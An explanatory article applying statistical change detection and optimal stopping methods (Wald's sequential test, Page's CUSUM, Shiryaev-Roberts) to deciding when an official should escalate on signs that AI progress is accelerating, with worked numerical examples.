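# Quickest change detection and optimal stopping as models for escalating on AI acceleration signals

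## When to stop watching and act

Quickest change detection is the branch of statistics that deals with detecting a change in the process behind a stream of readings as soon as possible, while keeping false alarms rare. *Quickest Change Detection* (Veeravalli and Banerjee, 2012) traces it to Walter Shewhart and E. S. Page, who wanted simple charts for spotting faults in industrial production. It is now also used to detect epidemics, earthquakes and intrusions into computer networks. An official who watches for AI speeding up its own development faces the same problem. Suppose an index of AI capability normally gains 3.75 points a quarter, but gained 7 and then 8 in the last two quarters. The official can escalate now or wait three months for another reading.

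Escalating and waiting can each be a mistake. If the pace has not changed and the two fast quarters were luck, escalating is a false alarm, which matters because the measures under discussion are drastic. Some come from GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* (Chan et al., September 2026), whose proposals include limits on how fast capabilities may grow and the power to interrupt high-stakes experiments, according to a report in Greek, InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026). A government that imposed these measures needlessly would hold up useful work, and people would be slower to believe its next warning. If the pace really has doubled, waiting is the more serious mistake. An intelligence explosion, in GovAI's sense, compresses years of AI progress into months or less, so waiting one quarter could use up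 much of the time available. How likely such an explosion is remains an open question. InfoCom also reports the paper's caveat that hardware limits, tasks that resist automation and diminishing returns to research could slow or prevent it.

### What the official would be reading

Two public indicators are the natural candidates. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) comes from Epoch AI, a research institute, and gives each model a single score fitted from many benchmarks, the standard tests on which developers compare models. One benchmark alone is no use for long, because models soon reach its ceiling. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method behind the index. Each model m has a capability C, each benchmark b has a difficulty D and a slope α, and the predicted score is

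score(m, b) = σ(α_b (C_m − D_b)),

where σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. Fitting all the values together puts models that never took the same test on one scale. It also assumes that one number can describe a model, which Ho and colleagues accept is a simplification.

The second indicator is the time horizon, published by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. A model with a one-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person an hour. The tasks are mainly software and research engineering, as *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) points out, so the measure covers much less than AI capability in general. Horizons grow by doubling, so steady progress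 is a straight line on a logarithmic scale. Ho and colleagues found that the logarithm of the horizon follows their capability score fairly closely (R² = 0.85).

On either indicator, *acceleration* means a lasting rise in the rate of progress. A high score doesn't count, and neither does one large jump after which the index returns to its old pace, although such a jump looks like acceleration for a quarter or two.

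### A standard example

An invented index makes the arithmetic easier to follow. It gains an average of 3.75 points a quarter before the change and 7.5 after it, and each quarter's gain includes independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 3 points. The 3.75 is a quarter of Epoch AI's rounded figure of about 15 ECI points a year. Everything else is assumed, including the doubling, the size of the noise and the independence of the readings.

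Independence is probably the weakest of these assumptions. If an index overstates the level in one quarter, that quarter's gain comes out too high and the next one too low. A frontier index also stays flat until someone releases a better model. The baseline, by contrast, is fixed on purpose. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) explains that if analysts keep refitting the trend to recent data, a continuous acceleration raises the trend along with the readings, and a break may never show.

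The *change point* is the unknown date on which the process behind the readings changes. In the example it might be 1 April 2027, when the average gain goes from 3.75 to 7.5. A *stopping rule* determines, from the readings so far, whether to raise the alarm now or wait for another reading. "Escalate after the first quarter with a gain above 9.75" is a stopping rule, but "Escalate in the last slow quarter" is not, because applying it requires knowing the next reading. The *detection delay* is the time from the change point to the alarm, so an alarm at the end of September 2027 would be six months late. The *mean time to false alarm* is the average wait until the rule triggers an alarm if nothing ever changes. A rule that triggers by chance in one ordinary quarter out of forty has a mean time to false alarm of ten years.

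The *log-likelihood ratio* measures what a single reading is worth as evidence. It is the logarithm of how much more probable the reading is after the change than before it, and in the standard example it works out as

log-likelihood ratio = 0.417 × (gain − 5.625).

The 5.625 is the midpoint between the two averages, where a reading is equally probable at either pace. The official's gain of 7 contributes +0.57 and the gain of 8 contributes +0.99, while an ordinary gain of 3.75 would contribute −0.78. The two fast quarters add up to 1.56, which means that gains like these are about 4.8 times as probable at the doubled pace as at the old one. That alone does not show that the pace has probably doubled. If, before those two quarters, the official had put the chance of a doubling at 1 in 20, the readings would raise it to about 1 in 5.

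*Information per reading*, also called the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average log-likelihood ratio of a reading taken after the change. With normally distributed noise, it is half the square of the shift, measured in standard deviations. Here the shift is 3.75 / 3 = 1.25, so the information per reading is 1.25² / 2 = 0.78. After four readings at the new pace, the running total averages 3.1, which corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 23. Halving the standard deviation from 3 to 1.5 would quadruple the information per reading. If the pace rose by half instead of doubling, the information per reading would fall to 0.20, and the official would need about four readings to get as much information as one provides in the standard example.

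### Why no rule removes both errors

Quarterly gains at the old and doubled paces overlap. Roughly one quarter in ten shows a gain above 7.5 at the old pace, and only half of quarters do at the doubled pace. Any rule for when to escalate therefore trades delay against the risk of a false alarm. The extremes are escalating immediately, which avoids delay but carries a high risk of a false alarm, and never escalating, which avoids false alarms but makes the delay endless.

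The simplest family of rules looks at one quarter at a time and sounds when the gain passes a fixed level. Shewhart's control charts work this way. For the standard example, with the change falling at the start of a quarter, the normal distribution gives these averages:

| Alarm when one quarter's gain exceeds | Mean time to false alarm | Average detection delay |
|---|---|---|
| 7.5 points | 2.4 years | 2 quarters |
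| 9.75 points | 11 years | 4.4 quarters |
| 12 points | 84 years | 15 quarters |

Raising the level from 7.5 to 9.75 points adds almost nine years without a false alarm and about seven months of detection delay, a trade many governments might accept. Raising it again to 12 points adds more than two and a half years of delay, and a warning system that takes nearly four years to detect a doubling is of little use.

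Rules that use earlier readings as well as the latest one do better, but they still trade speed against false alarms. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) shows this on a simulated series whose average shifts slightly at reading 500. Page's rule with a threshold of 2 detected the change 60 readings late. A threshold of 1 would have been quicker, but it gave a false alarm at reading 112. Once false alarms are rare, the delay of the best rules grows in proportion to the logarithm of the mean time to false alarm, divided by the information per reading. In the standard example, each further doubling of the mean time to false alarm then adds about 0.9 of a quarter to the delay.

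Repeating a test also raises the overall chance of a false alarm. A test with a 5% chance of a false positive, which may be acceptable for a single decision, has an 87% chance of at least one false alarm within ten years if it is run every quarter on fresh data. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) applies quickest change detection to the words a language model produces, where the same problem arises on a much shorter timescale. An answer there has about 120 tokens (words or pieces of words), so to keep false alarms to 1% of answers, the detector may misfire on only about one token in 10,000.

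*Optimal stopping* is the general theory of such choices. At each reading, the official compares the value of acting now with the value of waiting, which includes the chance to make a better decision after the next reading. Under the optimal rule, the official acts as soon as waiting is no longer worth more than acting. One version assigns explicit penalties to delay and false alarms. Others set a tolerable rate of false alarms and look for the shortest delay. None of them requires the official to be certain before acting, and waiting for certainty would mean a very long delay.

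### Three questions that get run together

A stopping rule on a capability index tests only whether progress has accelerated. It does not establish whether AI caused the acceleration or what anyone should do about it.

Either of the first two can occur without the other. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models the feedback from better AI to faster AI research with a reproduction number, like the one epidemiologists use for infections. When the number is above 1, each improvement leads to an even larger amount of further improvement across development cycles. In that model, the number can pass 1 before any acceleration is visible, and progress can also be fast while the number stays below 1. The faster progress since 2024 is a plausible example of speed from a source other than this feedback, because Ho and colleagues attribute it largely to reasoning models, which they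 describe as an algorithmic improvement.

Evidence that AI is automating AI research does not settle whether progress is accelerating. Automation may speed up progress, or, as *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) argues, more of it may be needed just to keep the present pace as research gets harder. The same review notes that the most informative data, such as internal productivity figures and records of code changes, belong to the AI companies. Anthropic's threshold, quoted in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, separates the two issues, with one clause on whether the rate of progress has doubled and another on whether automation plausibly accounts for much of the doubling.

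More data may not bring agreement on what to do. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, held an expert workshop on automated AI research in July 2025. Participants disagreed about whether progress would speed up or level off, and the workshop report traces this to different assumptions about how AI research works, which new data may not resolve. It concludes that extreme scenarios may be hard to detect or rule out in advance, but still recommends better indicators. That seems right, but the official cannot wait for the experts to agree. A response that takes few resources and is easy to reverse can make sense while the cause of the signal is in doubt. A response that takes many resources needs a better answer to the second question as well as the first.

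### How little has been written on this directly

The theory of change detection is old and extensive, but as of October 2026 nobody appears to have published a stopping rule for AI acceleration with a stated mean time to false alarm. In December 2025, Ho and colleagues built a detector for accelerations in their capability score, but they call it fairly ad hoc and suggest that sequential testing methods might be more reliable.

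Most later work on breaks in AI trends identifies them in retrospect. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of AI systems' judgement about experiments, reports that a measure it calls the compute multiplier doubled every 14 months before a break in December 2025 and every 3 months since (95% interval 1.7 to 5.0 months). It finds the break with a Chow scan, which fits separate lines before and after each possible date and picks the date where the split improves the fit most. The scan considers only dates with at least three models on each side, so it cannot detect a break until three models have come out after it. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) uses a CUSUM statistic, which shares its name with Page's alarm rule, and finds a shift in early 2024. However, it studies how far a single factor explains benchmark scores, and it judges significance by reshuffling the completed series. Both methods are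 reasonable for dating a past change, but neither gives an official a rule for what to do after the latest reading.

The closest model is in *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026), which treats progress as a sequence of separate improvements, called "ideas", with random waiting times. If progress is steady, ideas arrive at a constant average rate. If it is accelerating, each idea raises the logarithm of that rate by a fixed amount ℓ. An observer who knows the starting rate and ℓ, and who sees every idea arrive, decides once between the two hypotheses after n ideas. The gap between the predicted rates widens with each idea, so the total information grows roughly as ℓ²n³/6. For small ℓ, the number of ideas needed therefore grows only as ℓ to the power −2/3 as ℓ shrinks. With at most a 5% chance of either error, and the paper's illustrative settings for the strength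 of the feedback, the observer needs 130 ideas if each improves capability by 1%, and 9 if each doubles it.

These numbers apply to an observer with far better information than any government has. In the accelerating alternative, the speed-up also begins at the first observation, which removes the unknown date that makes the official's problem hard. Li and colleagues say that their test is "not an anytime alarm" and that its error bounds do not carry over to checking after every idea. They list the best anytime alarm with controlled false alarms and the treatment of an unknown change point among their open problems.

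## Wald's sequential test: has one developer's pace doubled?

Suppose an inspector gains access today to one AI developer's internal results and reads its gain on the standard example's index at the end of each quarter. The developer's pace is either the old 3.75 points a quarter or double that. Any doubling happened before the inspector arrived, and the pace stays constant throughout the inspection. This problem is easier than the official's because there is no change point to find. The inspector only has to choose between two hypotheses and decide how many quarters to read before choosing.

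Wald's sequential test grew out of a naval officer's complaint about the traditional method, which fixes the number of readings in advance. QuantEcon's *A Problem that Stumped Milton Friedman* describes how the US Navy compared two designs of projectile during the Second World War. It fired them in pairs, perhaps 1,000 times, and preferred a design that won more than 53% of the firings. Captain Garret L. Schuyler complained to Allen Wallis, who ran a group of statisticians at Columbia University, that an experienced ordnance officer could often see after a few hundred rounds that the rest would be a waste. Wallis and Milton Friedman worked on the idea, then took it to their colleague Abraham Wald.

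Wallis's recollection, quoted in Conversable Economist's *Lessons from World War II Statisticians* (2020), is that Wald was unimpressed at first and telephoned the next day to say that such tests might exist but would probably be less powerful than the usual ones. A day later, Wald called again to say that the tests did exist and were more powerful, and that he could explain how to make them. He published the method in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945), and statisticians now call it the sequential probability ratio test.

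### The test, step by step

The inspector begins by choosing two error rates. One is a, the chance of a false "yes" (concluding that the pace has doubled when it has not), and the other is b, the chance of a false "no". With a = 0.05 and b = 0.10, Wald's formulas give two boundaries:

upper boundary = ln((1 − b)/a) = ln(0.90/0.05) = 2.89

lower boundary = ln(b/(1 − a)) = ln(0.10/0.95) = −2.25

A running sum starts at zero. After each quarter the inspector adds that quarter's log-likelihood ratio, 0.417 × (gain − 5.625), and does one of three things. If the sum has reached 2.89, the inspector stops and accepts that the pace has doubled. If it has fallen to −2.25, the inspector stops and rejects the doubling. Anywhere in between, the inspector reads another quarter. Here is one possible run:

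| Quarter | Gain | Log-likelihood ratio | Running sum | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | +0.57 | 0.57 | read on |
| 2 | 8 | +0.99 | 1.56 | read on |
| 3 | 5 | −0.26 | 1.30 | read on |
| 4 | 10 | +1.82 | 3.12 | "yes" |

Gains of 4, 2 and 5 would instead have taken the sum to −2.45 and ended the inspection with a "no" after three quarters.

The inspector can apply the same rule without logarithms by tracking the developer's total gain. After n quarters, the inspector answers "yes" if the total is at least 5.625n + 6.9 and "no" if it is at most 5.625n − 5.4. If the total is between these two values, the inspector keeps taking readings.

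A "yes" means that the readings are at least 18 times as probable at the doubled pace as at the old one, not that the chance of a doubling is 95%. The official initially put that chance at 1 in 20, and a ratio of exactly 18 raises it to about 49%. Whether that justifies a drastic measure depends on the measure's drawbacks, which the two error rates don't take into account.

### How long the inspection takes

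The average length follows from a result known as Wald's identity: the average value of the sum at the moment of stopping equals the average number of readings times the average value of one reading. In the standard example a reading is worth +0.78 on average at the doubled pace and −0.78 at the old one. If the pace has doubled, the sum ends at the upper boundary 90% of the time and at the lower one 10% of the time, so

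average number of quarters = (0.90 × 2.89 − 0.10 × 2.25) / 0.78 ≈ 3.0.

If it has not doubled, the sum ends at the lower boundary 95% of the time, and

average number of quarters = (0.95 × 2.25 − 0.05 × 2.89) / 0.78 ≈ 2.6.

A test with a fixed number of readings needs more of them than the sequential test does. The average of n gains has a standard deviation of 3/√n. To keep both error rates at their set levels, the threshold must be 1.645 of these standard deviations above 3.75 and 1.282 below 7.5. The gap of 3.75 points must then equal 2.927 × 3/√n, which gives n ≈ 5.5, or six quarters after rounding up. On these figures, the sequential test saves more than half a year.

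Wald's formulas assume that the sum stops exactly on a boundary, but a reading can carry it past one. In the run above, the sum jumped from 1.30 to 3.12, passing the boundary at 2.89. The amount by which the sum passes the boundary is called *overshoot*, and it matters a good deal when each reading carries as much information as it does here. A numerical calculation that includes overshoot gives an average inspection of about 4.5 quarters if the pace has doubled and 3.9 if it has not. The extra readings lower the chance of a false "yes" to about 2.6% and of a false "no" to about 5%. A fixed-sample test with error rates that low would take about 8.2 quarters, so the sequential test still needs about half as many.

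QuantEcon found the same pattern in a simulation with the same two target error rates but different distributions. The actual error rates were 1.2% and 2.2%, and the average run lasted only 1.59 readings. An inspector who accepts error rates of 5% and 10% can decide sooner by moving the boundaries inwards. In the standard example, boundaries of roughly 2.2 and −1.5 should bring the error rates close to those targets.

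These are averages, and a single inspection can take much longer. Even if the pace has doubled, about one inspection in eleven is still unfinished after two years. A government that needs an answer by a certain date would have to limit the number of readings and accept that some inspections will end without a clear result.

### What Wald and Wolfowitz proved

Under certain conditions, no other test can offer a larger saving. Wald and Wolfowitz (1948) proved in *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test* that no test whose two error rates are no higher than those of Wald's test needs fewer readings on average, whichever hypothesis is true. *The sequential probability ratio test* (2003), a set of lecture notes from MIT, remarks that this result is unexpectedly strong, because it means no such test can reach a "yes" sooner on average even by taking longer to reach a "no".

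An official with a prior and a list of losses would arrive at the same kind of rule. QuantEcon's *A Bayesian Formulation of Friedman and Wald's Problem* reports that Wald and Wolfowitz reached their proof through a problem of this sort. The best rule in that problem is again a pair of boundaries on the likelihood ratio, and the losses affect only where the boundaries lie.

The theorem applies only when the readings are independent and all come from one distribution, and each hypothesis specifies that distribution completely. "The pace is 7.5 with a standard deviation of 3" meets the last condition, but "the pace has risen" doesn't, because it leaves the new pace unspecified. The theorem also compares tests by their actual error rates, which can differ from the target rates when Wald's approximate boundaries are used. It therefore doesn't establish that those boundaries are the best choice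 for an inspector whose targets are 5% and 10%.

Requiring two exact hypotheses could cause trouble, because a real developer's pace might have risen by half. The average gain would then be 5.625, the midpoint between the two hypotheses, so the sum would have no average drift and would cross a boundary only by chance. In the standard example, a crossing takes about seven quarters on average, and the answer is "yes" slightly less than half the time. Neither answer would be right, and the inspector couldn't tell this from the decision alone.

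### Why checking every quarter does no harm here

An inspector who uses an ordinary significance test must be careful about checking early. Medical statisticians know this problem from clinical trials, where doctors want to see results before the trial ends. In 1974 Klim McPherson published a note on it in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis* gives his main figures. Ten tests at the 5% level on accumulating data raise the chance of a false positive to nearly 20%. Each test must use a level of 1.07% to bring that chance back to 5%.

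The increase is smaller than for repeated tests on fresh data, because each look shares most of its readings with the one before. But it keeps growing with more looks. In the standard example, a one-sided test at the 5% level gives a "yes" when the total gain exceeds 3.75n + 4.9√n. At the old pace, the total varies around 3.75n by an amount that also grows with √n, so the threshold never gets further away relative to the noise. Someone who keeps looking will eventually get a "yes" even if the pace hasn't changed. McPherson's correction works for a number of looks chosen in advance, so it suits a trial with an end date better than a government that intends to keep watching.

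After n quarters, Wald's upper line is 1.875n + 6.9 points above the old trend. This margin grows linearly with n, while the standard deviation of the noise grows only with √n. The margin is never less than 2.4 standard deviations, and after 16 quarters it is more than 3.

There is also a short proof that holds for any number of looks. Every sequence of readings that ends in a "yes" is at least 18 times as probable at the doubled pace as at the old one, since that is the condition for a "yes". The total probability of these sequences is therefore also at least 18 times as high at the doubled pace. That total cannot exceed 1 at the doubled pace, so the probability of a "yes" at the old pace cannot exceed 1/18, or 5.6%.

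The 5.6% is slightly more than the 5% that the inspector asked for, because Wald's boundaries are approximations. By the same reasoning, the chance of a false "no" could be as high as 10.5%, although the two error rates cannot add up to more than 15%. Fischer and Ramdas (2024), in *Improving Wald's (approximate) sequential probability ratio test by avoiding overshoot*, point out that the boundaries ln(1/a) and ln(b) guarantee both rates. Here these are 3.00 and −2.30, so the guarantee requires very little extra evidence. Their own method recovers some of the time lost to overshoot by enlarging each step of the likelihood ratio as much as the false-"yes" guarantee allows once any excess over the boundary is cut off. In their simulations, this test stopped earlier than Wald's approximate one and still kept both errors within their limits.

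### Tests that stay valid at any time

The same argument supports a wider family of tests, which statisticians call *anytime-valid*. Suppose the inspector starts with £1 and bets against the old pace each quarter, at odds that are fair if the old pace still holds. If it does, the chance that the balance ever reaches £20 is at most 1 in 20, however long the betting continues, a result known as Ville's inequality. The likelihood ratio is the balance of one such betting account. The factor by which the balance changes in a quarter is an *e-value*, a quantity that is never negative and that averages at most 1 if the old pace holds.

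The inspector mainly gains flexibility. The inspection can stop early because the money has run out, or continue because the results look interesting, and the guarantee against a false "yes" still holds. The inspector also doesn't need to know the new pace. The £1 can be split between bets on a rise by half, a doubling and a tripling, and the combined account is still fair. This would help with the developer whose pace has risen by half, but it would slow detection when the pace has doubled. Fischer and Ramdas stress that the general method does not require independent readings.

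The test does require a correct description of the old pace. If the noise in the standard example had a standard deviation of 4 instead of 3, the inspector's factor would average about 1.8 in an ordinary quarter. The bets would no longer be fair, and the account would reach £20 far too often. If an AI index has a few years of history, the inspector probably knows the size of its noise less well than they would like.

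### If the pace doubles during the inspection

The test assumes that the pace is either ordinary or doubled for the whole inspection. That may be reasonable for a single audit, but not for a government that watches a developer for years. Suppose the pace is ordinary for the first five quarters and doubles at the start of the sixth. By then the inspector has closed the case with a correct "no" about 78% of the time and with a mistaken "yes" about 2% of the time. After a "no", nobody is reading the index when the pace changes. In the remaining 20% of cases the inspection is still open, but the running sum averages about −0.5, so the new readings usually have to raise it further to reach a "yes" than if it had started from zero.

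Removing the lower boundary keeps the inspector at work, but the test is still slow to detect a doubling that begins later. Each ordinary quarter lowers the sum by 0.78 on average, and each quarter at the doubled pace raises it by the same amount. After five ordinary quarters the sum is near −3.9, so it has to rise by 6.9 to reach an upper boundary of 3.0. That takes almost nine quarters at the doubled pace, compared with about four if the pace had doubled from the start (both figures ignore overshoot). Every ordinary quarter before the change delays detection by another quarter. After five ordinary years, a government would need about six more to notice a doubling.

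The error rates also lose their meaning, because a 5% chance of a false "yes" refers to one inspection with one decision at the end. Veeravalli and Banerjee explain that if the change point is unknown and has no probabilities assigned to its possible dates, the probability of a false alarm is not well defined. Change detection therefore uses the mean time to false alarm.

The inspector needs to test for a doubling that began in the first quarter, in the second, and so on up to the latest. *Sequential change-point detection* (Wang and Xie, 2022) therefore describes the problem as a repeated likelihood ratio test. The separate tests share most of their readings, so their results are correlated and the error rates are harder to work out. The calculation is easier, because the running sum drifts down before the change and up after it, and so, as Xie and colleagues note, reaches its lowest point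 at roughly the change point. Page's CUSUM measures the rise from that low point, so the decline during the earlier quiet quarters doesn't offset new evidence of a doubling.

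## CUSUM: catching a change whose date is unknown

The official now has to watch the standard example's index with no end date. The pace may double next quarter, in ten years or never. Page's CUSUM needs only one running number, W, which starts at zero. After each reading, the official updates it:

W(n) = max(0, W(n−1) + log-likelihood ratio of reading n).

When W reaches a threshold, the official raises the alarm. In the invented run below, the threshold is 2.76 and the pace doubles at the start of the fifth quarter.

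| Quarter | Gain | Log-likelihood ratio | W | Sum without resets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | −0.68 | 0 | −0.68 |
| 2 | 7 | +0.57 | 0.57 | −0.10 |
| 3 | 2 | −1.51 | 0 | −1.61 |
| 4 | 3 | −1.09 | 0 | −2.71 |
| 5 | 7 | +0.57 | 0.57 | −2.14 |
| 6 | 8 | +0.99 | 1.56 | −1.15 |
| 7 | 5 | −0.26 | 1.30 | −1.41 |
| 8 | 10 | +1.82 | 3.12 (alarm) | 0.42 |

The alarm comes at the end of the eighth quarter, four quarters after the change. The last four gains are the same ones that Wald's inspector saw before deciding "yes", and W ends at the same 3.12 because the four slow quarters before them have no effect on it. Without the resets, the sum would be 0.42, too low to raise the alarm.

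The reset discards past slow quarters because they are no evidence about whether the pace doubles later. The lucky gain in the second quarter raises W, and the poor third quarter cancels it. Xie and colleagues show that W is also the largest log-likelihood ratio over all possible starting dates, so when the alarm sounds, the official can estimate that the change began in the quarter after W was last at zero. That estimate is correct in this run, but with noisier data it could easily be off by a quarter or two.

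The official can also work in index points, adding up each gain's excess over 5.625, resetting the total to zero whenever it turns negative, and raising the alarm when it reaches 6.6. Quality engineers call the distance from the old average to this midpoint the reference value. According to Bourazas (2026) in *Statistical Process Control*, when the reference value is half the shift the user wants to catch, no other chart with the same mean time to false alarm detects a shift of that size sooner.

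### From factory inspection to a standing watch

Factory inspectors faced the same problem as the official. A machine can go out of adjustment at any hour, and the inspector sees only a sequence of sampled items. Anscombe, Godwin and Plackett (1947), in *Methods of Deferred Sentencing in Testing the Fraction Defective*, studied schemes that treat several defective items in quick succession as a sign that quality has fallen.

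In "Continuous Inspection Schemes" (*Biometrika*, 1954), Page proposed running Wald's sequential test repeatedly. Whenever a test ends in "no change", the inspector starts a new one with the next reading, and the first "change" stops the process. Page set the lower boundary at zero, which avoids the deficit that slows Wald's test when the pace doubles after some quiet quarters. According to the textbook *Change Detection Algorithms*, he chose zero by intuition and later work proved him right. Factories still use the rule, for instance to control the moisture of tobacco.

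### What Lorden and Moustakides proved

Average delay alone is not enough to determine which rule is best when the date of the change is unknown. For example, a rule that ignores the index and raises the alarm in exactly 20 years has a mean time to false alarm of 20 years, but it has no delay if the pace happens to double in the same quarter that the alarm is raised.

Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for reacting to a change in distribution*, therefore judged each rule by its worst-case delay, which is the average delay for whichever change point and earlier readings make it longest. The best rule has the shortest worst-case delay among all rules whose mean time to false alarm is at least some set value. For CUSUM, the average delay is longest if W is at zero when the change comes. The delays in the rest of this section all assume that starting point, so they are slightly pessimistic. If W has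 already risen by chance to 0.57, the alarm will usually come sooner.

Lorden proved that CUSUM is asymptotically optimal, meaning that the ratio of its worst-case delay to the shortest possible delay approaches 1 as the mean time to false alarm grows. Fifteen years later, George Moustakides proved that CUSUM is exactly optimal for every mean time to false alarm, including the short ones that someone watching quarterly data might have to accept.

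Lorden's criterion may be too pessimistic, since it assumes the worst possible readings before the change. In 1985 Moshe Pollak proposed a less pessimistic one, which averages over those readings and assumes the worst case only for the date of the change. Pepelyshev and Polunchenko (2015), in *Real-time financial surveillance via quickest change-point detection methods*, described the exact solution to Pollak's problem as still open except in two special cases. This matters little in practice, because CUSUM also comes close to the best possible delay under Pollak's criterion.

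The assumptions matter more, because the proofs require independent readings and exact knowledge of how they behave before and after the change. Pollak and Tartakovsky (2007), in *On Optimality Properties of the Shiryaev-Roberts Procedure*, concede that nobody realistically knows the distribution after the change, and treat the simple setting as a benchmark for the best one can hope for. The delays below are likewise the best an official can hope for.

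### The price of fewer false alarms

The relation between delay and false alarms follows from two short arguments, which Wang and Xie set out in full. After the change, W rises by 0.78 a quarter on average, so it takes about h/0.78 quarters to reach a threshold of h. Before the change, W keeps falling back to zero, and each new rise from zero has a chance of at most e^(−h) of reaching h, for the same reason that a false "yes" in Wald's test is rare. On average, then, at least e^h attempts go by before a false alarm, and each takes at least a quarter. A threshold equal to the logarithm of the desired mean time to false alarm is therefore high enough, and

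detection delay ≈ ln(mean time to false alarm) / information per reading.

This is the first-order law of change detection. When false alarms are very rare, no rule can do noticeably better.

For one false alarm in 20 years, or 80 quarters, the law gives a delay of ln(80)/0.78 = 5.6 quarters. That is too long, because the bound e^h does not account for overshoot. An official who used the law would set the threshold at 4.38 and get a false alarm about once in 108 years, with a delay of 6.2 quarters. The law is therefore a poor way to set a threshold on quarterly data, though it is a good guide to how delay grows.

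David Siegmund's approximation corrects for overshoot. Sandeep and Mukhopadhyay (2024), in *A Multi-objective Economic Statistical Design of CUSUM Chart*, use it because it is simple. It takes the threshold in standard deviations of the index, which here means dividing h by 1.25, and adds 1.166 for the overshoot:

b = h/1.25 + 1.166

mean time to false alarm = (e^(1.25b) − 1.25b − 1) / 0.78

detection delay = (e^(−1.25b) + 1.25b − 1) / 0.78

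With h = 2.76, b is 3.37 and 1.25b is 4.22. The first formula then gives about 80 quarters and the second about 4.1 quarters. The table below shows the trade-off at other thresholds. Its last column assumes that the pace never changes.

| Mean time to false alarm | Threshold | Detection delay | Chance of a false alarm within five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 0.79 | 1.7 quarters | 92% |
| 5 years | 1.52 | 2.6 quarters | 63% |
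| 10 years | 2.12 | 3.3 quarters | 39% |
| 20 years | 2.76 | 4.1 quarters | 22% |
| 100 years | 4.31 | 6.1 quarters | 5% |

The approximation agrees well with exact calculation. Moustakides, Polunchenko and Tartakovsky (2009), in *Numerical Comparison of CUSUM and Shiryaev-Roberts Procedures for Detecting Changes in Distributions*, solved the equations numerically for a shift of one standard deviation. At one threshold, they found a mean time to false alarm of 99.3 readings and a delay of 5.85, compared with 101 and 6.1 from Siegmund's formulas.

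Making false alarms ten times rarer, from one in 2 years to one in 20, adds about 2.4 quarters to the detection delay. Whether that is acceptable depends on how fast events move after the change. The added delay is smaller than for a rule that looks at one quarter at a time. With the alarm level at 12 points, that rule takes 15 quarters to detect a doubling, while CUSUM with the same mean time to false alarm takes about 5.9. The advantage almost disappears when there is a false alarm every 2.4 years, with delays of 1.9 quarters for CUSUM and 2 for the single-quarter rule. Xie and colleagues add that Shewhart's chart is the best possible rule for the narrower purpose of catching the change on the first reading after it.

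A mean time to false alarm of 20 years sounds safer than it is. The mean is an average over very unequal waits, and a false alarm can come early. Because W keeps returning to zero, the rule is always starting afresh, and an alarm is about as likely in one ordinary year as in another. The waiting time is then roughly exponential, a limit that *An CUSUM Test with Observation-Adjusted Control Limits in Change Detection* (2023) derives for a family of CUSUM rules with high thresholds. The chance of at least one false alarm within five years is

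1 − e^(−5/20) = 22%,

or roughly one in five. Half of all such watches would have a false alarm within 14 years. A government that wants no more than a 5% chance over a five-year term needs a mean time of almost 100 years, and would wait about a year and a half for a real doubling instead of a year.

The delay also varies. With the 20-year threshold, about 7% of real doublings would still be undetected after two years.

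### Better measurement buys more than a lower threshold

An official who finds a delay of 4.1 quarters too long could lower the threshold to 0.79. That cuts the delay to 1.7 quarters but makes false alarms ten times as frequent. Halving the noise in the index, from a standard deviation of 3 points to 1.5, cuts the delay to about 1.5 quarters and keeps the mean time to false alarm at 20 years.

The first-order law explains the difference, because the false-alarm rate affects the delay only through its logarithm, whereas information per reading grows with the inverse square of the noise. At one false alarm in 20 years, a modest reduction in noise, to a standard deviation of 2, cuts the delay to 2.3 quarters, while a standard deviation of 4 raises it to 6.2 quarters and one of 6 to more than ten. To get a delay of 2.3 quarters at the original noise level, the official would have to accept a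 false alarm about every three and a half years.

Reducing the noise may be hard. Averaging four indexes with independent errors would halve the noise, but indexes built from the same benchmarks share many of their errors. Still, a government should probably spend its warning-system money on better measurement before arguing over the threshold.

### The Shiryaev-Roberts rule

CUSUM picks out the starting date that best fits the readings. The Shiryaev-Roberts rule, which Albert Shiryaev and S. W. Roberts introduced in the 1960s, adds up the likelihood ratios for all possible starting dates instead. Its running number also needs only the latest reading:

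R(n) = (1 + R(n−1)) × likelihood ratio of reading n.

On the eight gains in the first table, R takes the values 0.5, 2.7, 0.8, 0.6, 2.8, 10.4, 8.8 and 60. For a mean time to false alarm of 20 years, the threshold is about 39, so this rule would also raise the alarm in the eighth quarter.

CUSUM is the best rule by Lorden's worst-case criterion. But Pollak and Tartakovsky proved that when the change lies far in the future and the watcher restarts the rule after each of many false alarms, no rule with the same average time between false alarms has a shorter average delay than Shiryaev-Roberts.

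The margin depends on the size of the change. Moustakides and colleagues calculated both delays for a range of shifts, and these are some of their results, in readings:

| Shift, in standard deviations | Mean time to false alarm | Worst-case delay: CUSUM | Worst-case delay: Shiryaev-Roberts | Delay to a distant change: CUSUM | Delay to a distant change: Shiryaev-Roberts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
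| 1 | 100 | 5.85 | 6.71 | 5.59 | 5.46 |
| 0.1 | 1,000 | 243 | 299 | 206 | 194 |
| 0.01 | 1,000 | 819 | 955 | 683 | 485 |

The shift in the standard example is 1.25 standard deviations, a little larger than in the top row. For shifts of about this size, the choice between CUSUM and Shiryaev-Roberts changes the delay by less than one reading in either direction. For much fainter shifts, Shiryaev-Roberts can detect a change that comes long after monitoring begins with nearly 30% less delay.

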